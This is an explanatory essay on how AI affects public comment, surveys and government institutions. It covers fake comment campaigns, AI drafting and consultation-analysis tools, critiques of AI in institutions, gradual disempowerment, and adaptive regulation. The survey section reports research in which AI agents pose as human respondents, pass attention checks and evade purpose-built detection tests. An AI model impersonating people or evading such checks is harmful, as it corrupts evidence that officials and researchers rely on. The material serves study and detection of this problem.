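Officials have three main ways to learn what people think, and each assumes something different about the sender.

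| Channel | What officials hope to learn | What effort shows | Why identity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a proposed rule | Facts and arguments they have missed | Little, since one good point is enough | The writer may claim experience or expertise |
| Letters to a representative | What constituents want | How strongly the sender feels | The sender should live in the district |
| Surveys | What everyone thinks, including people who never write | Nothing, since answering should be easy | Each answer should come from a different real person |

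Now that chatbots can write long personal letters, such a letter is no longer good evidence that the sender cares. Someone who asks a chatbot to put their real opinion into words, and sends the result under their own name, isn't deceiving anyone. But it is deceptive to pose as many people, or to use the name of somebody who never agreed.

### Fakes before and after language models

The largest known fraud in public comments happened without a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a report by New York's attorney general that Arbel (2021) covered for the Associated Press.

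The broadband industry paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Marketing companies were supposed to recruit real people with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to the report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). On the other side of the debate, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). Three of the marketing companies had to pay $4.4 million, four years after the comments (Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*).

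Analysts could spot many of the 2017 fakes because software had built them from templates. A sentence with eight parts and three wordings for each part has 6,561 versions, all with the same structure. Weiss showed in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that a language model could avoid this weakness. In October 2019 he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write about Idaho's planned changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His program submitted 1,001 comments in four days, 55.3% of all the comments the government received, and he then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people, recruited online and given some practice, to tell the fakes from other comments. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. Agency staff might have done better, but the model was also tiny compared with today's.

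The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy legislator would not answer an obviously robotic message. Writing for Brookings, they report that the student and AI emails had virtually identical response rates on gun control and health. On education, the AI emails got a higher response rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

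A reply is weak evidence that anyone was fooled, since a legislator's assistant can send a standard answer to almost anything. Some legislators told the researchers that they could spot fakes by the lack of local detail, or because their districts were so small that they knew people's names. Today's models can easily add local detail, such as the name of a school, but a legislator who knows the people in a small district still wouldn't recognise an invented name.

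### Twenty thousand emails and a 7–5 vote

In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted on fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Its board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted tools for letter-writing campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, says it is unclear how the campaign used AI.

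The agency's staff contacted a small group of the senders. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. The result is alarming, but five replies are very little evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of false names could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People who had never written may also have been more likely to answer, because the question surprised them. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had approached more than half a million people, so only about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine messages.

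California Environmental Voters, which supported the rules, points to North Carolina, where constituents also told officials that they had not sent the messages in their names. The group wants California prosecutors to investigate.

Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The word "swayed" in the headline overstates the evidence, though, because board members had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments were opposed, and many people at the meeting worried about the cost.

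### Are officials supposed to count?

Many administrative lawyers think fake comments do less damage than these numbers suggest. US federal agencies must consider the comments they receive and answer any that raise a significant issue, but the process is not a vote. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published guidance on fake and mass comments in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). In an attached statement, an ACUS senior fellow supported a warning against treating the process as a "plebiscite". The scholars who advised ACUS concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulation.

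On this view, the 18 million fake comments wasted the FCC's time but should not have changed its decision, and perhaps they didn't. The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines for a repeal their chairman had wanted from the start. The attorney general's report said only that many of the comments had provided "cover" for the repeal.

But officials do respond to the number of comments. In 1999 American bank regulators dropped a plan to make banks monitor their customers' transactions after one regulator received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. When the FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, its chairman cited the nearly four million comments it had received. California's air board includes elected politicians, who are entitled to care how many of their constituents object. The lawyers are right about what federal agencies must do, but their reply doesn't describe well how politicians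 behave.

Journalists also report comment totals, which anyone could inflate in 2026 without using AI. Regulations.gov, which most federal agencies use, asked people who attached a file how many others they represented, and added any answer up to 999,999 to the public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on a proposal with 310 comments, which had over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grants, although the site had posted only about 165,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for a single aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

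High comment counts are also a poor sign of AI use, because the growth began long before chatbots. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Much of the increase comes from a small number of proposals that attract huge organised campaigns.

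Language models can also produce false evidence, which remains a danger even if officials ignore comment totals. ACUS recommends software that groups identical comments, but a model can write a thousand different ones, each with its own argument and invented experience. Weiss's fake comments discussed costs and insurance coverage and included personal stories. Courts had already blocked federal approval of Medicaid plans in three states because officials had not properly considered objections of this kind. A fake comment about a patient's experience could therefore do more harm than one that only adds to the count.

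People who write genuine comments also lose out, because an official who wants to ignore real opposition can now dismiss it as probably AI-written.

### Surveys with no one behind the answers

A good survey avoids some of these problems because the pollster chooses whom to ask. But many online surveys use panels of volunteers who are paid a little for each survey, which gives them a reason to let AI answer for them.

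Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered survey questions as if it were a person. He gave it an invented person's age, income, education and politics, and a general prompt of about 500 words. It imitated human reading speeds and typed with occasional mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks for inattentive respondents. It nearly always declined tasks that few people can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

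Westwood also calculated how many fake responses could mislead a pollster. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, which averaged 1,599 respondents, adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it.

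This shows that an agent can complete a survey, but it doesn't show that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a fake respondent must also join a panel, build a believable history, escape checks that compare its behaviour across surveys, and be invited to the right survey. To get 52 fakes into a random sample of 1,600 from a panel of 100,000, an attacker would need about 3,250 accounts. The objection is sound, although the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have ties to Prolific, which runs such a panel.

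*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how common fake respondents are. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective test flagged typing that was too fast, too even or pasted in unusual ways. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some of those who failed were probably people who had pasted in an answer.

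A study paid for by Prolific found even less AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood complained that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool. Still, both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found no statistically significant difference between Prolific's users and the people they tested in person.

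Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never detected it. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while people were paid $1, so using it to collect survey payments would lose money. Someone trying to manipulate a poll doesn't need to make a profit, however. At that price, 52 fake answers would cost about $324, though getting them into the sample would be much harder than generating them.

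Real people can also submit answers that aren't their own. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Surveys that anyone can open are more vulnerable than managed panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a small survey about foot care in which responses jumped from 32 in the first three weeks to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Many government consultations use the same kind of open link.

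### Proof of identity, hearings and random samples

Westwood thinks the technology to verify "real human participation" exists and only the will to use it is lacking, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) recommends that survey companies check phone numbers, public records and locations. These checks are reasonable for people paid to take part, but in a public consultation they could deter a worker from describing an employer's safety failings, or an immigrant from commenting on immigration rules. They would also exclude some people without a phone or the right documents.

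ACUS prefers lighter measures, including checking that commenters are human and letting people remove comments that used their names without permission. An agency could also check a random sample of senders. If the Californian regulator had heard back from 400 randomly chosen senders, it could have estimated the share of false names to within about five percentage points. It would have needed to find their contact details independently, because a fraudster who gave his own email address could use it to confirm the message.

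Even a small change to how people make submissions to government can shut some of them out. In April 2026 Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, whose office decides appeals over access to environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email, partly because of long AI-written submissions. People now have to use a web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which staff worried about accessibility and one pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form.

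In-person hearings keep out invented people but attract an unrepresentative crowd. In *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found that only about 15% of speakers at Massachusetts planning meetings supported new housing, although most of the state's voters had backed an affordable housing law in a 2010 referendum. People with young children or evening jobs often can't attend.

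Random samples deal better with both problems. A pollster can post invitations to randomly chosen addresses. Westwood thinks this method is probably immune to his agent because nobody can volunteer. It costs more and takes longer than an online panel, and many people never reply. Governments can also bring a random group together to hear evidence. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends discussing abortion and recommended legalising it, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. No government could do this for every technical rule, and a random group is unlikely to include anyone who knows what a new standard would do to a furnace installer's business. Agencies would still need comments for arguments, but they could use samples to measure support.

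ACUS wrote its guidance before ChatGPT existed. It is now studying how agencies process comments, including with AI tools, and asked for the public's views in October 2026. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), ACUS's full membership will not take up the subject until December 2027 or June 2028.

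## Does AI strengthen or weaken the institutions that use it?

Institutions can also use AI for their own reading and writing. Whether that strengthens them depends partly on how well the tools work, which researchers have begun to measure. It also depends on something much harder to measure, which is how an institution changes when its people stop doing the work themselves.

### Sorting the answers to a consultation

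The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or hired consultants usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes and then go through every response, noting which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, uses language models to write the list. Policy staff approve or change it, and the models then match each response to the themes.

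Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people checked Consult's choices for 87,738 answers. The team measured agreement with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × shared themes / (2 × shared themes + themes that only one side chose)

Consult's choice of themes agreed more closely with a single reviewer's (an average score of 0.816) than two reviewers' choices agreed with each other (0.710). On this measure, if Consult picks themes A and B and a reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 0.8. A reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers ended up with identical themes for 65%.

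The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the test can't show that because the reviewers always saw Consult's suggestions before they decided. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually each end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is mediocre. If each reviewer independently left Consult's suggestions unchanged for 73% of answers, both would do so for the same answer only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and any other matches would require them to make the same change. In a fairer test, people would choose themes without seeing Consult's.

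The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers software that the department developed to find themes in consultation responses. According to Highways Magazine, the software found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, but 90% in live pilots, where it was compared with a list that people had validated. The consultations may have differed in difficulty, but people who start from a machine's list also tend to keep most of it, which could raise the pilot figure.

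Consult is more convincing as a guide to which concerns are most common. In the benefits test, correcting its errors moved themes by only half a place in the rankings on average. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found nearly identical rankings in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, although the F1 score was lower, at 0.76.

Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the old method costs up to £100,000 per consultation and that early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. The savings depend on how much checking officials do. Reviewers in the benefits test took a median of 19 seconds per answer, and at that pace one person would need about 530 hours to check 100,000 answers. In September 2026 the team was still testing Consult on a few live consultations and planned a wider launch in 2027.

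### A machine that drafts compromises

Other researchers have tried using AI to help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which more than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age, without talking to one another directly. The process had four steps:

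1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model wrote many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick a winner.
3. Each person criticised the winning statement.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group chose among them.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's revised statements included dissenters' criticisms and did not simply reflect the majority view. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British people produced similar results.

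A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. In a 2025 essay, members of the team argued that AI mediation could let many more people deliberate than can fit in a room. The trials support that claim better than they support any claim about politics, because no participant had to give up money or power to reach agreement.

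### Drug reviews, regulations and judgments

Evidence for other government uses of AI is weaker. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that summarises documents and helps with scientific reviews. During an earlier pilot, an FDA official had said that AI cut some of his review tasks from three days to minutes. In July, several employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones, so they had to check its work. These accounts don't measure whether Elsa saves time overall. To find out, the FDA would need to compare how long complete reviews take with and without it, including the time spent checking its work.

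Governments have also started to draft laws with AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions a Brazilian city that did so in 2023, and plans by the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transportation department wanted Google's Gemini to write most of the text of new rules, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be "good enough". Many of the department's rules concern the safety of aircraft, pipelines and cars.

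Officials have used AI to cut rules too. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, had a tool meant to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. That shows the tool was fast but not that its decisions were right, and an employee said it had misread the law in several places.

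Some American judges use AI for research and drafting. In October 2025, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used it on rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. Experiments have had mixed results. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a problem that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. The model applied the legal rule correctly every time, while the judges did so about half the time. But Jonathan Choi found that language models' interpretations of legal texts could change with the wording of the question. Even perfect consistency has a drawback, since judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result.

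### If drafting took no time at all

Even a perfect drafting tool would shorten only part of the work. In 2009 Congress's audit office examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years each on average. Suppose drafting takes 20% of that time, or 9.6 of 48 months. If AI made drafting instant, the rule would still take 38.4 months. More generally, if a task takes a share *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the share of time saved is

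time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With *p* at 20%, drafting ten times faster saves 18% of the total time, and drafting instantly saves 20%. Over a four-year process, that difference is about one month.

Besides shortening drafting, AI can search old records, test how a rule would affect different businesses and sort public comments. The table below uses invented but plausible shares and an assumed tenfold speedup for each of these tasks.

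| Step | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and analysis | 12 | 1.2 |
| Drafting | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Reading and answering comments | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Notice and waiting periods | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Reaching agreement within government | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Total | 48 | 22.1 |

Saving more than half the time would be a large improvement. But waiting and bargaining would then take up 87% of the remaining time, so better AI could save little more.

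These steps are slow for different reasons. The law usually gives the public 30 or 60 days to comment on a proposed federal rule because a small trade association may need that long to notice the proposal and consult its members. A company with a good AI system could respond in a day, so a shorter period would favour those with the most resources. An appeal takes time because somebody who hasn't heard the case has to consider both sides. Bargaining might become quicker if an AI system like the Habermas Machine suggested compromises, but the people bound by a deal would still have to accept it.

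Repealing a rule generally takes the same steps as making one, so a tool that can mark 100,000 regulations for deletion in a few weeks doesn't let an agency delete them that quickly. Faster drafting can lengthen the later stages. If agencies write three times as many proposals, the White House office that reviews important rules has three times as many to review, unless the agencies drop the weaker ones first.

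Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments benefit from AI only if they also reorganise their routines, responsibilities and data. He offers no new measurements, but the claim is plausible, because an agency that buys a drafting tool and changes nothing else can gain only a little.

### A "death sentence" for institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) describe AI as "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They consider the gains from AI irrelevant because by institutions they mean mainly the shared norms that guide an organisation's members. A court could therefore process more cases than ever and still decay as an institution. Their argument has three main premises.

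The first argument is that AI undermines expertise. Institutions pass on knowledge when people do the work and teach their successors. People lose practice if AI does the work well, and have to spend time fixing its mistakes if it does the work badly.

Hartzog and Silbey's second premise is that AI cuts decision-making short. When software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, for example, patients may never learn what rule it applied, so nobody can challenge the rule. Software also has no career or conscience to put at risk. Hartzog and Silbey contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American nuclear missiles false and did not pass it on.

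The third premise is that AI isolates people, because they ask a chatbot what they would once have asked a colleague. An institution then loses the arguments and friendships that hold it together.

Hartzog and Silbey think institutions won't keep to the usual safeguard of using AI only where a person remains accountable and can check the results. Their reasons are that shortcuts save money and that people are tired and busy.

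The evidence is strongest for the loss of skills. A study of four Polish medical centres, published in 2025, looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. It also covers only one visual skill, so the result may not apply to tasks such as writing a legal judgment. The evidence that AI isolates people in institutions is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42% of workers who had received careless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy, but this is little evidence of how people respond to careful work done with AI.

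Their claim that AI systems rarely produce truly original ideas is hard to defend after the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. But the point about moral courage doesn't depend on originality, because an AI system could work out that an order is unlawful and still have no authority to refuse it.

In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, says Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work. Many people who use a chatbot for legal help would otherwise have none. Jotwell's review of both articles notes that Perlman wrote much of his reply with Claude's assistance and that law school deans have reasons to favour AI, but his point is still a good one. Departments often already paid outside consultants to do the reading that Consult does. In those cases civil servants have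 little expertise left to lose, even though Consult seems a clear case of officials handing over the work of listening to the public.

The Jotwell reviewer, Paul Horwitz, argues that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling long before ChatGPT, so AI may be worsening an existing decline rather than causing one. That would weaken the claim that AI by its nature destroys institutions. But it isn't very reassuring, because an institution already in trouble is also more likely to buy a cheap tool and check it badly.

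Hartzog and Silbey identify real dangers, but their conclusion is much stronger than their evidence supports. Petrov's case supports giving a person the authority to overrule an automated system, but it doesn't show that the system should not exist.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, concerns a more distant danger. They ask what keeps institutions serving people in the first place, and argue roughly as follows:

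1. States, companies and other large systems serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
2. AI could eventually replace people in most of these roles.
3. An institution that no longer depends on people has less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make it.
4. Competition pushes institutions to make the change anyway, since those that keep slower and costlier people fall behind.
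5. Losses in one area make the others harder to resist. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence the state.

This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it. The law could change in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues, in a passage that Kolt quotes, warn that the legal system might become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans".

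Some historical evidence supports the first premise. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, though political scientists dispute how far oil is the cause. But Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Votes and rights can therefore protect people even when the economy doesn't depend on them.

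Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and whose cooperation the state still needs. Neither oil states nor pensions settle the matter, because no country has ever had an electorate whose labour was almost entirely unnecessary.

Another reply is that AI could also strengthen citizens. A tenant with a capable AI adviser can follow a planning dispute that previously only a developer's lawyers could follow. This helps only if the adviser is loyal to the tenant and officials still have to respond to the tenant's objections. This possibility is a reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not refute the argument about incentives.

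The best-known data on AI disempowerment come from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs. Those conversations can't show whether governments will go on needing taxpayers, so the case for gradual disempowerment rests on argument. The most useful early evidence would be about revenue and staffing. A government that drew a growing share of its income from a few AI companies while employing fewer people would be moving in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

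### What a summary leaves out

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also work by simplifying the world. A census puts people into categories, and a price reduces everything about a product to one number. Farrell and Shalizi reject both the hope that AI will replace bureaucracy and the fear that it will make governments all-powerful.

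Every simplification leaves something out, and the omissions can hurt some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators could mix good wheat with bad so that the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system was technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes, with grievances that are even harder to explain because nobody can say exactly what a large model leaves out.

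"Can Institutions Keep Pace with AI?" argues that AI will help with some problems. It could translate between the jargons of the US armed services, whose different terms cause serious misunderstandings, and bring together information scattered across an agency's offices. But AI can't settle a conflict between goals. A wartime government has to divide steel between weapons and civilian needs, and no calculation shows how much of one is worth how much of the other, so someone has to make that choice and be accountable for it.

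AI also won't necessarily make officials obey. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders relied on AI-written reports instead, officials could shape the documents that the AI reads.

The easiest part of Farrell and Shalizi's argument to test is their claim about rare information. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who thinks AI is good at grouping familiar opinions but poor at noticing a new one. One unusual comment can matter more to a regulator than 10,000 familiar ones if it points out a danger the agency had missed.

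Consult's evaluation can't resolve this objection. The ranking test left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as raising a point that was not on the list, but Consult had no option to do so. If officials had relied on its choices alone, that step would not have shown them which answers raised new points.

Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that people also miss rare points, especially after reading dozens of responses in an afternoon, so the software should be compared with a tired reader. They can also point out that the transport department's tool searches specifically for rare themes. An agency could test both claims by hiding a few unusual but important comments among thousands of ordinary ones, then counting how many the software and the human readers find.

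Farrell and Shalizi rely mostly on history and theory, and say they aren't trying to predict the future. Their weakest step is inferring that even much better AI will have serious blind spots because statistical models generally do best on common cases. It probably will have some, but we need experiments to find out whether they will be worse than the ones a bureaucracy already has.

Leaders may also act on what they expect of AI before it can do the work. When asked after the 2024 election whether firing many government experts would harm national security, someone close to DOGE replied that it wouldn't, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026. This is a single anecdote, but an agency that fires its experts too early cannot easily get them back.

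### Rules that nobody has time to learn

If governments did overcome the limits on speed, they might use AI to produce rules so fast that people could not know what the law was at a given moment, as Kolt warns. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had long before listed constant changes to the rules among the ways a government can fail to make law at all.

US federal agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, or about 12 every working day. If AI helped them issue ten times as many, there would be 120 a day. Most would not apply to any particular business, but its owner would have to find out which ones did. Kolt adds that AI could write rules that adjust continuously, or that demand more precautions than a person could take. AI enforcement would add to the burden by catching many small violations that people now commit unknowingly and get away with.

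AI could help people keep up with changing rules, because it can read as fast as it writes. A restaurant owner could ask an assistant each morning whether any rules had changed. Kolt also notes that AI could make the law more consistent, which would help people follow it. But the owner would have to trust the assistant's account of rules she had never read, and she would still be liable if it was wrong. She would also have little chance to object to a rule before it took effect.

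This argument is about a possible future. The waiting periods that limit how much time AI can save also protect people against it. American agencies must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, and a government that wanted to make rules as fast as AI allows would first have to weaken that requirement.

### Regulators that rent their tools

Institutions have already begun to depend on AI companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their products for a dollar for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents. Low prices let agencies try the tools at little risk, but they also encourage staff to build their routines around a product before anyone knows what it will cost later.

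An institution can also lose access to an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to the tool. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. A judge suspended the order the next month. The FDA's AI tool, Elsa, reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude, so a dispute over weapons and surveillance could have interrupted drug reviews.

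A conflict of interest arises when an agency regulates the company that supplies its AI. The Department of Transportation oversees the safety of self-driving cars, including those of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. If the department uses Gemini to draft a rule on self-driving cars, a Google product will help write the rules for a Google affiliate. There is no evidence that Gemini favours Waymo. But a slight bias in which risks a draft mentions would be hard to notice, particularly for officials told that "good enough" would do.

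Kolt adds that because there are only a few leading models, a legislature, an agency and a court could all use the same one. They might then make the same mistake, which the court would be less likely to catch. He also says AI systems might influence the rules that govern them. Anthropic has credited several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, though that document is company policy, not law.

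Regulators also depend on AI companies for staff. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, and hiring from companies gives governments knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere. But companies can pay far more than most public bodies, and officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason not to offend it.

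Xavier argues that a government cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier, and that public bodies should review their dependence on suppliers at least twice a year. One way to reduce that dependence is to publish a tool's code, as the Incubator for AI does with Consult, so that other teams can inspect it or adapt it to a different language model. A regulator could also give the same drafting task to models from two competing companies and have its staff examine every difference between the drafts. This comparison would not reveal a bias that both models shared, and the regulator would need to keep enough experts to judge which draft is better.

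## Can laws be made to adapt faster, or AI development be slowed?

AI tools can speed up the drafting of rules, but bargaining and waiting periods take up much of the time. To close more of the gap, governments can either write laws that are quicker to change or slow down AI development.

### Changing a rule without a new law

A legislature can set a law's aims and let another body change the details. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the Commission can change the computing threshold for "systemic risk", and either the European Parliament or the national governments can veto the change within three months.

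The Montreal Protocol on CFCs has the best record with a power to tighten limits without each country ratifying the change. Once the treaty covers a chemical, a two-thirds majority of member countries can tighten the limits on it. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notice. Governments used this power in 1990 and 1992 to turn the original 50% cut into a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries. Adding a new group of chemicals takes much longer because each country has to ratify the change. Governments agreed in 2016 to limit HFCs, which had replaced CFCs, but the United States didn't ratify that agreement until 2022.

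The usual objection is that accountability is weak, since voters cannot dismiss the officials who make the changes. Lobbyists may also have more influence over a technical update than over a new law, because companies follow such updates closely and few other people do. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and in 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out what an AI regulator may change, which is hard for models that do not exist yet.

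### Expiry dates and sandboxes

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, was due to expire after a year. Before then, legislators narrowed that requirement and extended the law to July 2027.

Legislators can also renew a law without much thought. Congress put an expiry date on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and extended the section repeatedly. The public learned only from a leak in 2013 that the government was using the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When it next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped because opponents needed only to block a renewal, but it had achieved little while the collection was secret.

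Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help regulators learn what permanent rules should cover. A regulator lets a few companies try a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's AI office opened in July 2024 and chose mental-health chatbots as its first subject. The following March, the governor signed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. Utah moved very quickly, but one state's experience with one product is limited evidence.

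The best-studied sandbox is the one Britain's financial regulator has run since 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered it. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but it doesn't show that customers were safer. A sandbox can also become a way around the rules if its exemptions last longer than an experiment needs. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total.

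### Emergency orders

American drug law shows how emergency powers can help regulators act faster. Chemists used to evade bans on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, by slightly altering the molecule, and officials had to ban each new version separately. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used its emergency powers to ban all closely related versions at once, for two years.

Police and other agencies then came across these variants about 90% less often than in the two years before, GAO reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). But traffickers still had ordinary fentanyl, and deaths from synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2022. Scientists also objected that the order covered thousands of untested substances, some of which might be harmless or useful as medicines. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary ban, then made it permanent in 2025.

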